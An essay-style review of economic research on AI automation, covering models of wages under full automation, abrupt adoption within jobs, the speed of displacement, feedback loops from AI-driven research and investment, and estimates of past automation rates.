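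He also argues that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as people used to, they would earn what they earned before. A competitive economy already uses workers where they add most, so they must add at least that much outside the zone. The argument weakens if production also needs land or minerals, because the zone would have to compete with AGI for those resources.

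Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply, point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while today's workers are somewhere in between. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage is 1 when machines do nothing and 1 again under full automation, so workers lose nothing compared with a world without machines. But a worker who was earning 6.8 partway through would see their wage fall to 1.

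Thompson and colleagues also doubt that doubling compute and labour would always double output, since rare earth minerals may run short and people's demands change as they grow richer. They question whether any amount of compute could replace an athlete, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Growth without limit does not require machines to do everything, so the athlete example matters less than it seems to. A more troubling political objection is that workers may not receive what they add to output if the owners of AI become overwhelmingly powerful. Restrepo's results all assume that workers do receive it.

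### Smooth and jagged transitions

Whether wages move gradually toward this end state depends on what limits automation. Restrepo compares two extremes. If methods for automating work exist but compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when it becomes worth the compute. Workers leave the task gradually, pay in each occupation follows a continuous path, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the methods are missing, employment in a task drops as soon as a breakthrough makes it possible to automate, and pay may jump up or down.

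In this second case, a group of workers is hit hardest when machines learn the last task the group can do. Until then, its pay includes a premium because its skill is scarce and everyone would like to automate the work. The breakthrough removes that premium, and the workers have no other task to move to. Total wages can also drop at such moments, though they eventually reach the same end point.

Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion about compute. If AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks, firms still have to build the computers to run it, and people keep doing the work in the meantime. Wages fall gradually as the machines arrive. Once machines have replaced everyone in those tasks, further investment raises wages again if people have other work to move to.

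Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and missing capabilities to limit others. They think the whole transition could be slow, because machines would cost far more than people for many tasks. A shortage of compute would therefore protect workers from sudden losses. Workers would be more exposed if a large stock of compute sat idle until better algorithms were developed.

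### Must full automation lower wages?

Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that economic theory alone cannot determine whether full automation would raise or lower wages. Full automation here means that machines can produce everything people consume, using inputs that cost less than the human labour now involved. Almost any model then implies much higher output, with a much smaller share of it going to labour. Average pay depends on both, so it could rise or fall.

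The answer depends on how closely machines substitute for people, and on whether doubling all the capital and labour would double output.

| If capital and labour doubled, output would | Wages if machines are close but imperfect substitutes | Wages if machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than double | Unclear | Fall |
| Double | Rise | Unclear |
| More than double | Rise | Rise |

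A machine that cheaply does a person's job probably lowers pay within that industry, but it need not lower wages across the whole economy. Trammell compares robots to extra people. A larger population does not make each person poorer if the stock of equipment grows in proportion, and the same is true of adding robots. People get poorer if the robots crowd them out of something that cannot grow, such as land, which fits Korinek and Suh's result about minerals. Trammell thinks such crowding is weak at present because natural resources account for only a small share of income, but that could change in an economy many times larger.

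Wages can also fall without crowding. Some capital, such as an office or a crane, helps people work, while other capital produces things without them. If technology improves the second kind much faster, investors move their money into it, leaving workers with few tools. In one of Trammell's examples, this drives wages towards zero even though doubling both capital and labour would double output. In a comment below the essay, he called this channel important and said it might make him more pessimistic than Matthew Barnett, another commenter, who considers wages below subsistence plausible.

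Trammell also criticises Korinek and Suh's calculation of how low wages would settle. The result depends on which parameters are held fixed as machines become better substitutes, and Trammell reports confirming with Korinek that their choice has no particular justification. The criticism seems right, and it applies to the size of the drops in general. In the model described above, the floor is A because one unit of capital is assumed to do the work of one unit of labour. The loss of scarcity follows from the model's logic, but the 85 percent figure is not an estimate of how much real workers would lose.

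Wages follow different paths under other assumptions. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms' data make machines more productive at tasks the machines already do. If tasks are complementary enough, wages stagnate in the long run because higher productivity raises them exactly as much as crowding workers into fewer tasks lowers them. If tasks substitute for one another easily, automation can stop before it reaches all human work, and wages keep growing.

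### Abrupt adoption within a job

All these models treat tasks as separate units that machines take over one at a time. In real jobs, the value of doing one task well often depends on how well the others are done. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs where the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task ruins the whole. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

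Suppose a worker divides an eight-hour day equally among four tasks. The quality of each task is half the number of hours she spends on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. With two hours per task, each quality is 1, so output is 1. If a machine takes over one task and does it at quality θ, she has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.33, and output becomes 2.37 × θ. Output therefore rises even if the machine is only half as good as she was. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

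Suppose that output sells for 1 a unit and a machine rents for 1.4 per task. At a quality of 0.97, the firm automates nothing, because automating two tasks would raise output by 2.76 but cost 2.8. At 0.98, automating two tasks raises output by 2.84, so it is worth the rent. Automating only one task is still not worthwhile, because it would raise output by just 1.32. A 0.01 gain in quality therefore takes the firm from automating nothing to automating half the job, and output almost quadruples.

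Adoption is abrupt here even though progress is perfectly smooth, and this doesn't require an exponential trend. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result for tasks that follow one another in a workflow. Automating a step brings more benefit if AI can also do the neighbouring steps, so much of the benefit arrives only when AI is reliable enough to handle a long chain of steps.

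The worker in the example may well gain from the jump. After paying for the machines, the firm has 1.04 to share with her, and this rises to 2.04 if machine quality reaches 1.1. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures that add up the automatable tasks in a job will overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

But pay per worker can rise while the number of workers falls. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas and a co-author describe a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten in total, nine workers lose their jobs. If lower prices attract enough new customers, the firm hires more workers instead.

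Wages also depend on which tasks machines take over. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that pay tends to fall if the remaining tasks need less expertise than before. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the opposite example of an accounting clerk whose routine bookkeeping is automated. The remaining exceptions and client questions are harder, so fewer people qualify for the job and those who do may earn more.

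Workers are most at risk when only one of their tasks is left to automate. Imas and his co-author suppose that automating a task costs 10 million dollars. The firm saves little if nineteen other tasks still need a person, but it saves the whole wage if the task is the last one. The two therefore worry more about truck drivers, whose work consists of a few core functions, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight. A reader drew a gloomier conclusion from the same argument, that jobs with twenty tasks may look safer and pay better for years while machines become able to do nineteen of them elsewhere, and then suddenly disappear. Gans is more cautious, writing only that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible, because the worker is more productive but the firm has a better alternative to her.

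A sudden change in one job does not imply a sudden change in the average wage. Firms differ in their costs and in the quality they need, so they would cross their automation thresholds at different times, and the average wage could change quite smoothly. It would change abruptly only if a single improvement in AI pushed a large part of the economy past those thresholds at once. That is possible, since many firms use the same few AI systems, but these models of a single job cannot show how likely it is.

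### The same automation at different speeds

Workers in Korinek and Suh's model switch to new tasks instantly and at no cost. Real workers need time to switch, and *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a working paper from Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, studies what happens when they don't have enough. Levy Yeyati fixes the share of tasks that machines eventually take over and varies only how quickly firms reach that share.

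Adoption follows a logistic curve. If machines eventually do the work of a share ī of workers, and κ is the speed of adoption, the flow of displaced workers peaks at ī × κ/4 a year. Suppose ī is 40 percent. With κ at 0.2, adoption takes about 22 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, and at the peak 2 percent of workers lose their jobs each year. With κ at 0.8, it takes five and a half years and the peak is 8 percent.

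In the model, displaced workers wait to retrain because retraining capacity is limited. As the queue grows and wages in the remaining jobs fall, more of these workers give up looking for work and never return to the workforce. Faster adoption therefore leads to higher peak unemployment and a permanently smaller workforce, even though machines end up doing the same tasks as they would under slower adoption.

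Wages are a misleading measure of how the speed of adoption affects workers. When adoption is fast, retrained workers enter new jobs sooner and push down pay in those jobs. Later, pay is higher than it would have been under slow adoption, because so many people have permanently left the workforce. If pay per worker ended up 5 percent higher but a tenth of the workforce had left, average pay across everyone, counting those without work as earning nothing, would be about 5.5 percent lower.

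Levy Yeyati finds that firms adopt AI faster than is best for society, because none takes account of how its layoffs lengthen the retraining queue for everyone else. The best speed rises with the number of people the retraining system can handle, so he would invest in retraining and then let adoption accelerate, rather than simply slow AI down.

The direction of these results is plausible, but their size is very uncertain. The simple version of the model leaves out productivity gains that could raise demand for workers, and Levy Yeyati says the harm may shrink or reverse later as AI raises output. The results also depend heavily on whether people who give up on work never return. If half of them came back when wages recovered, much of the permanent damage would become temporary, though still long and painful.

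## Whether automation speeds up further automation

Most of the wage models above take the pace of automation as given, but automated work can change that pace. Machines can do research that leads to better machines, raise output, which funds more machines, and build other machines. If these effects are strong enough, the pace of automation keeps rising.

Almost every technology helps to improve itself a little, so a feedback loop may exist and still be too weak to matter for long. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of the loop's strength, which is whether a technology's growth rate falls, holds or rises as it improves while the number of researchers, the supply of computers and all other outside inputs stay the same. Suppose the technology's quality is 100 and improves by 10 points a year, a growth rate of 10 percent. If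 the yearly improvement is 15 points when quality reaches 200, the growth rate has fallen to 7.5 percent and the loop is fading. If it is 20 points, growth has held steady at 10 percent. If it is 30 points, growth has risen to 15 percent and will keep rising as long as the loop stays this strong.

The strength of a loop is the percentage by which the yearly improvement rises when the technology gets 1 percent better. Growth slows if the strength is below one, stays exponential at one, and accelerates above one. When a loop has several steps, its strength is the product of the strengths of those steps. For example, if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes an AI 2 percent more capable, and a 1 percent more capable AI makes 0.4 percent more improvements a year, the loop's strength is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

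### Better machines from automated research

Research had a feedback loop before AI, because past discoveries help researchers make new ones, but past discoveries also use up the easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of this loop is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress has needed more and more research effort. AI adds a second loop, in which better AI does more of the research. If the older loop has a strength of 0.4, the new one has to add more than 0.6 before progress accelerates without extra people or computers.

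*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even as new ideas take more work to find, if more contributors work in parallel and share what they learn. Printing and digital networks helped contributors do this. The paper reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a continuing sequence of systems in which each helps produce a successor that can make further improvements with fewer resources.

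Fully automating AI research would not guarantee that progress accelerates, because research also requires computing power for experiments. An AI that writes the code for an experiment in a minute still has to wait for the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest. If experiments limit the pace of research, faster coding will speed up research much less than it speeds up coding.

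### More machines from higher output

The second loop runs through investment. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, that 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and that capital is initially worth two and a half years of output. An economy that starts with 250 units of capital therefore produces 100 units in its first year. It invests 20 and loses 12.5 to wear, so its capital grows by 3 percent.

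If machines do every task, doubling capital doubles output and therefore investment, so capital keeps growing at 3 percent and the loop has a strength of one. If people still do some essential tasks, doubling capital less than doubles output, and the loop's strength is below one. Higher saving doesn't change the loop's strength. With 40 percent of output invested, the fully automated economy would grow much faster, at 11 percent a year, but the growth rate would stay constant.

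AI companies have a smaller version of this loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more computers. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this already happens, but they add that most of the money AI companies spend comes from investors rather than customers. The loop therefore depends on investors' expectations, which can change quickly in either direction.

Robots that build robots are a special case of the same arithmetic. Suppose a robot needs two years to reproduce itself and its share of the factories, mines and power stations it uses, and everything lasts ten years. The stock then grows by 40 percent a year and doubles in about two years. If reproduction takes eight years, the stock grows by only 2.5 percent a year and doubles in 28 years, and if it takes more than ten, the stock shrinks.

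The robot loop weakens if people have to do part of the work. If only people can do the final wiring, for example, yearly output cannot exceed the number of robots they can wire. The loop accelerates if robots get better at building robots. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit into ten years. Shortages of minerals or energy would stop this at some point, though nobody can be sure how soon.

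These loops can be much stronger together than separately. Under full automation, the investment loop has a strength of one, so any contribution from research pushes the total above one and growth accelerates. This is the core of the argument for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti list a 2023 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu, Korinek and Suh's model and Epoch AI's *GATE* among the works that highlight this possibility. *GATE* lets users change the assumptions about computing power, algorithms and automation and see the effects on the whole economy. The argument is valid, but it assumes that machines do everything. A scarce resource can also pull the total below one if research contributes little.

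Output can also explode while automation slows. This can happen in *Data-Driven Automation*, where firms' data both improves machines and extends the range of tasks they can do. The human share of tasks falls as a power law of time. For instance, if it halved between year 10 and year 20, it might not halve again until year 40, or again until year 80. The automation rate in that example falls from 10 percent a year to just over 1 percent.

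### Simulations with weak links

Jones and Tonetti combine the research and investment loops in one model and fit it to American data. In the model, research uses the same mix of people and machines as other production, so automating one automates the other. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. Automation therefore leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation.

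The March 2026 version of the paper reports results from running the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. In the second, the entire economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been exceptionally fast.

| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines at a task, relative to people | 3.6% | 9.5% |
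| Automation rate at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | About 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Combined strength of the loops | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Eventual outcome | Growth slowly approaches 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

Infinite income is impossible, so the date marks the point at which the model stops being usable. Growth accelerates in both cases, but in the first hardly anyone would notice, because income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. Part of this gain comes from an assumption that has little to do with AI. Other influences on productivity initially reduce growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and Jones and Tonetti assume that this drag slowly fades to zero. Once the drag is gone, its removal has added at least as much to growth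 as the half-point rise expected by 2075.

The combined strength measures how much growth leads to further growth. In the first case, where it is 0.95, a 1 percent rise in total output eventually raises income per person by a further 0.95 percent through extra research and better machines. That rise funds more research, which raises income again, but each round is smaller than the last, so the total is finite. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, long-run growth in income per person is 0.95 × 1 / (1 − 0.95), or 19 percent a year. When the combined strength is 2.06, each round is larger than the last.

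A strength of 0.95 is close to one. If the long-run share of income going to capital were 38 percent instead of the 36 percent that Jones and Tonetti calculate, the strength would be 1.01 and growth would eventually explode. In their approximate formula, the threshold is a starting automation rate of about 1.75 percent a year. The estimate of 1.7 percent comes from a language model's judgements about past tasks, so it cannot show which side of the threshold the economy is on. For decades, though, growth would be almost the same at 0.95 as at 1.01.

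The numbers have also changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put income at 19 percent above trend by 2060, but they now put it at 13 percent. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raised growth in the fast case, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", to 13 percent in 2040.

The value of labour depends more on what happens to the last few tasks than on how fast the economy grows. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The labour share settles at about 63 percent, so average pay rises roughly as fast as output, even in the fast case. If machines eventually do everything, the labour share falls to zero. If people keep 3 percent of tasks for ever, the labour share rises to 100 percent and growth slows to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at their work. If AI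 continues past patterns, nobody could tell these three futures apart from growth figures for the next 75 years.

### Why the last tasks cause the delay

Weak links make most of the gains from automation arrive late. The formula behind Jones and Tonetti's calculation for infinitely productive machines shows why. If such machines take over tasks worth a share s of national income and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by the following amount, where σ is again the elasticity of substitution:

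(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. The same calculation for unlimited cognitive work, if such work is worth a third of national income, gives a rise of 19 percent, close to Jones and Tonetti's figure of about 18 percent.

The same formula shows how the gains build up as infinite productivity spreads.

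| Share of national income from tasks with infinite productivity | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times |
| 100% | Unlimited |

(Calculated with an elasticity of 0.3.)

Raising the share of work that is automated from 90 to 99 percent increases output more than all the automation before it. An economy can therefore automate most of its work and grow only a little richer, so it has only a little more to spend on research. This is why the explosion takes so long even when the feedback loops have a combined strength of 2.06. A simplified, single-equation version of the model explodes after about 22 years, whereas the full simulation takes nearly 40.

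The 18 percent figure holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out anything the displaced workers and machines could produce elsewhere. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were just as useful there, output would rise by about 79 percent instead. Few redundant programmers would make good electricians at short notice, so the true figure is probably between the two, and closer to 18 percent at first. The full simulations do let workers move between tasks, and assume they can do so freely.

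### The case for a faster acceleration

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor replies to Jones from the optimists' side and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

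In reply, the blogger accepts most of the model but disputes one input, the date at which machines can do general physical work. He or she expects robots to match a typical person at such work around the end of this decade. On this view, the elasticity of substitution would soon stop mattering, because the remaining weak links would no longer involve human labour. The blogger also argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti could not have seen the effect because their data end between 2017 and 2023.

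The point about the data is fair, because a record that ends in 2023 provides little evidence about later AI systems. The blog's forecast for robots is weaker. It relies mainly on rapid progress in computer-based tasks, along with some research on robot dexterity, and on the claim that the trend carries over to physical work. Moravec's paradox is a good reason to doubt that claim, or at least to expect a delay.

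The two sides are closer than their forecasts suggest. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once machines do everything, so much of the dispute is about when machines will take over the last essential human tasks. But the elasticity would still matter for growth after that. If energy became the weak link, it would limit output just as human labour does now. This change would hurt workers much more than growth, because the high income from scarcity would go to the owners of energy instead.

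### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The research loop should show up first in AI companies, which use their own products to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff copied short pieces of code out of chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and that coding agents wrote and edited whole files from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced on his blog.

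All of these figures come from companies that sell AI, and none of them measures progress in research, since lines of code and money spent are closer to inputs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company calls an example of Amdahl's law. Judgement about what to study may be another constraint. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. There is some evidence that this is changing. In Anthropic's own comparison, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

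Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They estimate that gaining one point requires algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient, meaning they need that much less compute for the same result. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 15 percent more effort eventually yields 15 percent more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

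They estimate that the actual gain is about 9 percent per point, based on a productivity figure they think is very likely too high. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. The company's models gained 16 points over that period, and a 9 percent gain for each point compounds to about a fourfold increase. The survey figure also covers only engineers' work, and research needs computers as well. If people's work makes up a third of research effort, which is close to one estimate of its share of the cost of training a model, the gain would be only about 3 percent per point.

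However, the 15 percent threshold is no more certain than the 9 percent estimate. One study that Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use in the calculation, estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, so the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster and progress has not sped up to match, the return on research would be lower and the threshold higher.

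The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. If productivity had doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gain would be 19 percent a point, well above the threshold. Nobody has published the data that would rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak now but getting stronger. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That caution seems right, and the gap between 9 and 15 percent is little reason for comfort.

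Tests outside the companies have found much smaller contributions, at least when AI works alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Six AI models then tried to improve an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about four percentage points of improvement. The models made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but the same is true of many problems in AI research.

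Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Many researchers say that AI agents take only the low-hanging fruit. If so, each new model could bring a burst of quick improvements and then a lull, until a later model can reach higher fruit. Anyone who measured progress during a burst would greatly overestimate how much automation speeds up further automation.

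Bursts can also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model has two stages of 50 days each, and AI speeds up only the second. Making that stage ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 55, and making it a hundred times faster cuts it to 50.5. Further progress on the second stage can then save at most another half day. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

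Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might have little effect on the automation rate in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful for most other work. AI can speed up its own development with only the narrow capabilities. They think these are more likely to accelerate in the near term, in tasks such as software and mathematics where a computer can easily check the answer. Progress could later spread, for instance if AI systems became able to learn new work from very few examples. Until then, machines could take over programmers' remaining tasks at a rapidly rising rate while the automation rate for nurses and electricians hardly changed.

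## How fast work was automated in the past

Machines have helped people design and build better machines for generations. If automation compounded strongly, the automation rate should have risen over that time. In Jones and Tonetti's estimates for American private business, that rate has hardly changed since 1950.

Jones and Tonetti made these estimates using Deep Research, an OpenAI tool in which a language model looks for sources and writes a report. For each sector, the model first listed 100 or 150 essential tasks that people could do in principle (the paper's text and its published instructions give different numbers). It then estimated, at ten-year intervals, what percentage of each task machines had taken over. The sector's automated share is the unweighted average of these percentages.

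The shares for private business imply the following rates.

| Period | Automated share at start and end | Tasks newly automated each year, out of 100 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | 33% to 55% | 0.9 | 1.6% |
| 1975–2000 | 55% to 72% | 0.7 | 1.9% |
| 2000–2023 | 72% to 81% | 0.4 | 1.7% |

(Rates calculated from the shares.)

The share of tasks done by humans has halved about every 40 years, which is exponential decline. The number of newly automated tasks has more than halved, so a chart of the automated share seems to level off. It is therefore accurate to call this history exponential or slowing, but not compounding.

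Jones and Tonetti note that a computer chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Between 1975 and 2023, the human share of tasks fell from 45 to 19 percent, so for each tenfold increase in transistors, people lost about 11 percent of their remaining tasks. The comparison is crude because many of the machines that replaced people were not computers. Still, it fits Hanson's view that tasks are spread over many orders of magnitude of difficulty.

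The automation rate may not stay near 2 percent a year. Transistor counts grew fifty-million-fold in about fifty years, or roughly 40 percent a year. If AI capability grew fourfold a year and each tenfold gain still automated 11 percent of the remaining tasks, the automation rate would be about 7 percent a year. This is only an illustration, because transistor counts and AI capability are very different measures, but it shows that the steady rate in the past may have depended on a steady pace of technical progress.

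The rate also varies a lot between sectors.

| Sector | Years | Automation rate | Time for the human share to halve | Yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 43 years | 1.7% |
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 41 years | 1.2% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 35 years | 3.3% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 29 years | 1.7% |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 22 years | 1.8% |
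| Computers | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 17 years | 12.8% |

(Rates and productivity growth from Jones and Tonetti; halving times calculated. Productivity growth here means growth in output that extra workers and equipment do not explain.)

Even in the computer industry, the human share took about 17 years to halve. Automation looks most like compounding in software, where its rate rose substantially over the period, but the rise could also mean that many software tasks happened to be just beyond what machines could do. Software automated its tasks twice as fast as retail, yet productivity grew at almost the same pace in both.

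### How reliable are the labels?

All these rates depend on one language model's judgements. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. Their published instructions look unfinished, since those for the car industry tell the model to consider what fraction of farms have automated each task.

Small errors matter more as the human share shrinks. If the automated share in 2023 was 79 percent rather than 81, the automation rate since 2000 was 1.3 percent rather than 1.7. If the share was 83 percent, the rate was 2.2 percent. An error of two percentage points could therefore hide an acceleration or suggest one that didn't happen.

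The result also depends on how finely the model divides up the work. Say the list has 100 tasks, of which people did 28 in 2000 and 19 in 2023. If the model had split each of the 19 remaining tasks in two, people would have gone from 47 tasks to 38, and the automation rate would have been 0.9 percent instead of 1.7. Nothing in the data determines whether managing a factory is one task or ten. The instructions also told the model not to neglect tasks that machines now do entirely, which may have led it to list too many of them.

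Jones and Tonetti check what happens if the true automation rate is half their estimate. The rate is still constant, but one of their main conclusions, about how much faster machines improve than people, no longer holds. According to their accounts, the productivity of labour as a whole grew by 2.3 percent a year, partly because workers were concentrated on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, this effect adds 1.43 points of growth for each percentage point of the automation rate. A rate of 1.7 percent therefore explains all the growth, leaving none to attribute to people getting better at their work. Halving the rate leaves 1.1 points to explain in other ways. The minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people then drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and in software it becomes negative.

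Estimates of how much automation contributed to growth are similarly unstable. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. The figure falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

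A better test is to compare their rate with an estimate made by a different method. Restrepo (2025), in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, estimates how many tasks American workers lost to robots, software and computer-controlled machine tools between 1980 and 2016. He takes the fall in each industry's labour share that automation can explain, then assigns the losses to groups of workers according to where they worked and how much routine work they did. The average worker lost 15 percent of their tasks in 36 years, or about 0.5 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti's shares imply that, over the same years, people lost nearly half of the tasks they still did in 1980.

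The two methods' estimates therefore differ by a factor of about four, partly because Restrepo counts only automation that uses computers, while Jones and Tonetti count every kind of machine. It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is error. The historical automation rate seems to have been between 0.5 and 2 percent a year.

### Did pay fall where automation rose?

The labour share has fallen much less than the human share of tasks, partly because two forces have nearly cancelled each other out. As machines improve, the tasks they do account for a smaller share of income, as in the furniture example, while the automation of new tasks moves income from workers to the owners of capital. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no new tasks had been automated after 1950 but machines had kept improving, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. Instead, it rose to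 42 percent. The two forces may not stay balanced, and the labour share could fall quickly if machines took over new tasks much faster than they improved at old ones.

Averages can also hide losses in particular jobs. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for such losses using 1,505 expert ratings of how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They compared the ratings with job features recorded in O*NET, an American database of occupations. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained only about 15 percent of the variation in the ratings, while the 25 most useful job features explained about 55 percent.

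Most of these features are mundane. The best predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. Hanson explains that repetitive tasks and controlled indoor conditions also suit machines, while creative thinking and close contact with other people do not. The best predictors stayed the same for twenty years, whereas a new kind of automation would probably have changed them. Hanson's comparison of automation to settlers is based on this stability. According to a May 2025 note in Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, five more years of data made little difference.

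Scholl and Hanson also found no link between changes in a job's automation and changes in its pay or employment. Hanson reports that only one of the six relationships they tested was statistically significant, and it suggested that employment grows when automation rises.

The average rating did not rise significantly either, which seems hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's figures. Hanson acknowledges that the experts' standards may have drifted, in which case automation could have increased a lot without raising the ratings. The ratings may also have missed some automation because they describe a job as it is at the time. Once a machine has fully taken over a task, that task may no longer seem part of the job. For example, an office worker who no longer files paper may not think of her job as more automated.

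The data are also thin, with fewer than two ratings per job on average. Random errors in the ratings would make a real effect on pay harder to detect. Scholl and Hanson conclude that workers have little to fear if an automation revolution does come, but that goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from a period without one.

Studies that compare groups of workers instead of jobs find large effects. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) follows the approach of earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, dividing American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the country. Between 1980 and 2016, when a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by about 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by about 8 percent. When a group gained 10 percent more tasks from new kinds of work,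 its relative wages rose by 8.5 percent. Automation and new tasks together explain between 67 and 84 percent of the changes in relative wages among the groups.

Both findings can be true, because workers move between jobs. In a simple example, clerks and receptionists both earn 20 an hour, and people without degrees do both jobs. When software takes over much of the clerks' work, some clerks apply for jobs as receptionists, and pay in both jobs drops to 18. A researcher who compares the two jobs finds no effect on relative pay, even though automation cut pay in both by a tenth. The loss does show up when the researcher compares people with and without degrees.

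This explains the lack of a link with pay better than the lack of one with employment, since the number of clerks should still fall. Noise in the ratings and lower prices that attract more customers may partly explain the employment result. The studies also cover different years, and much of the rise in American wage inequality came before 1999.

The group comparisons measure only relative wages, so they can't show whether a group ended up better or worse off. If automation lowered one group's pay by 12 percent relative to others but raised everyone's pay by 15 percent through higher productivity, that group would be better off. If it raised everyone's pay by only 5 percent, the group would be worse off. The measured relative decline would be 12 percent in both cases. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore use a model of the whole economy to estimate what happened to real wages.

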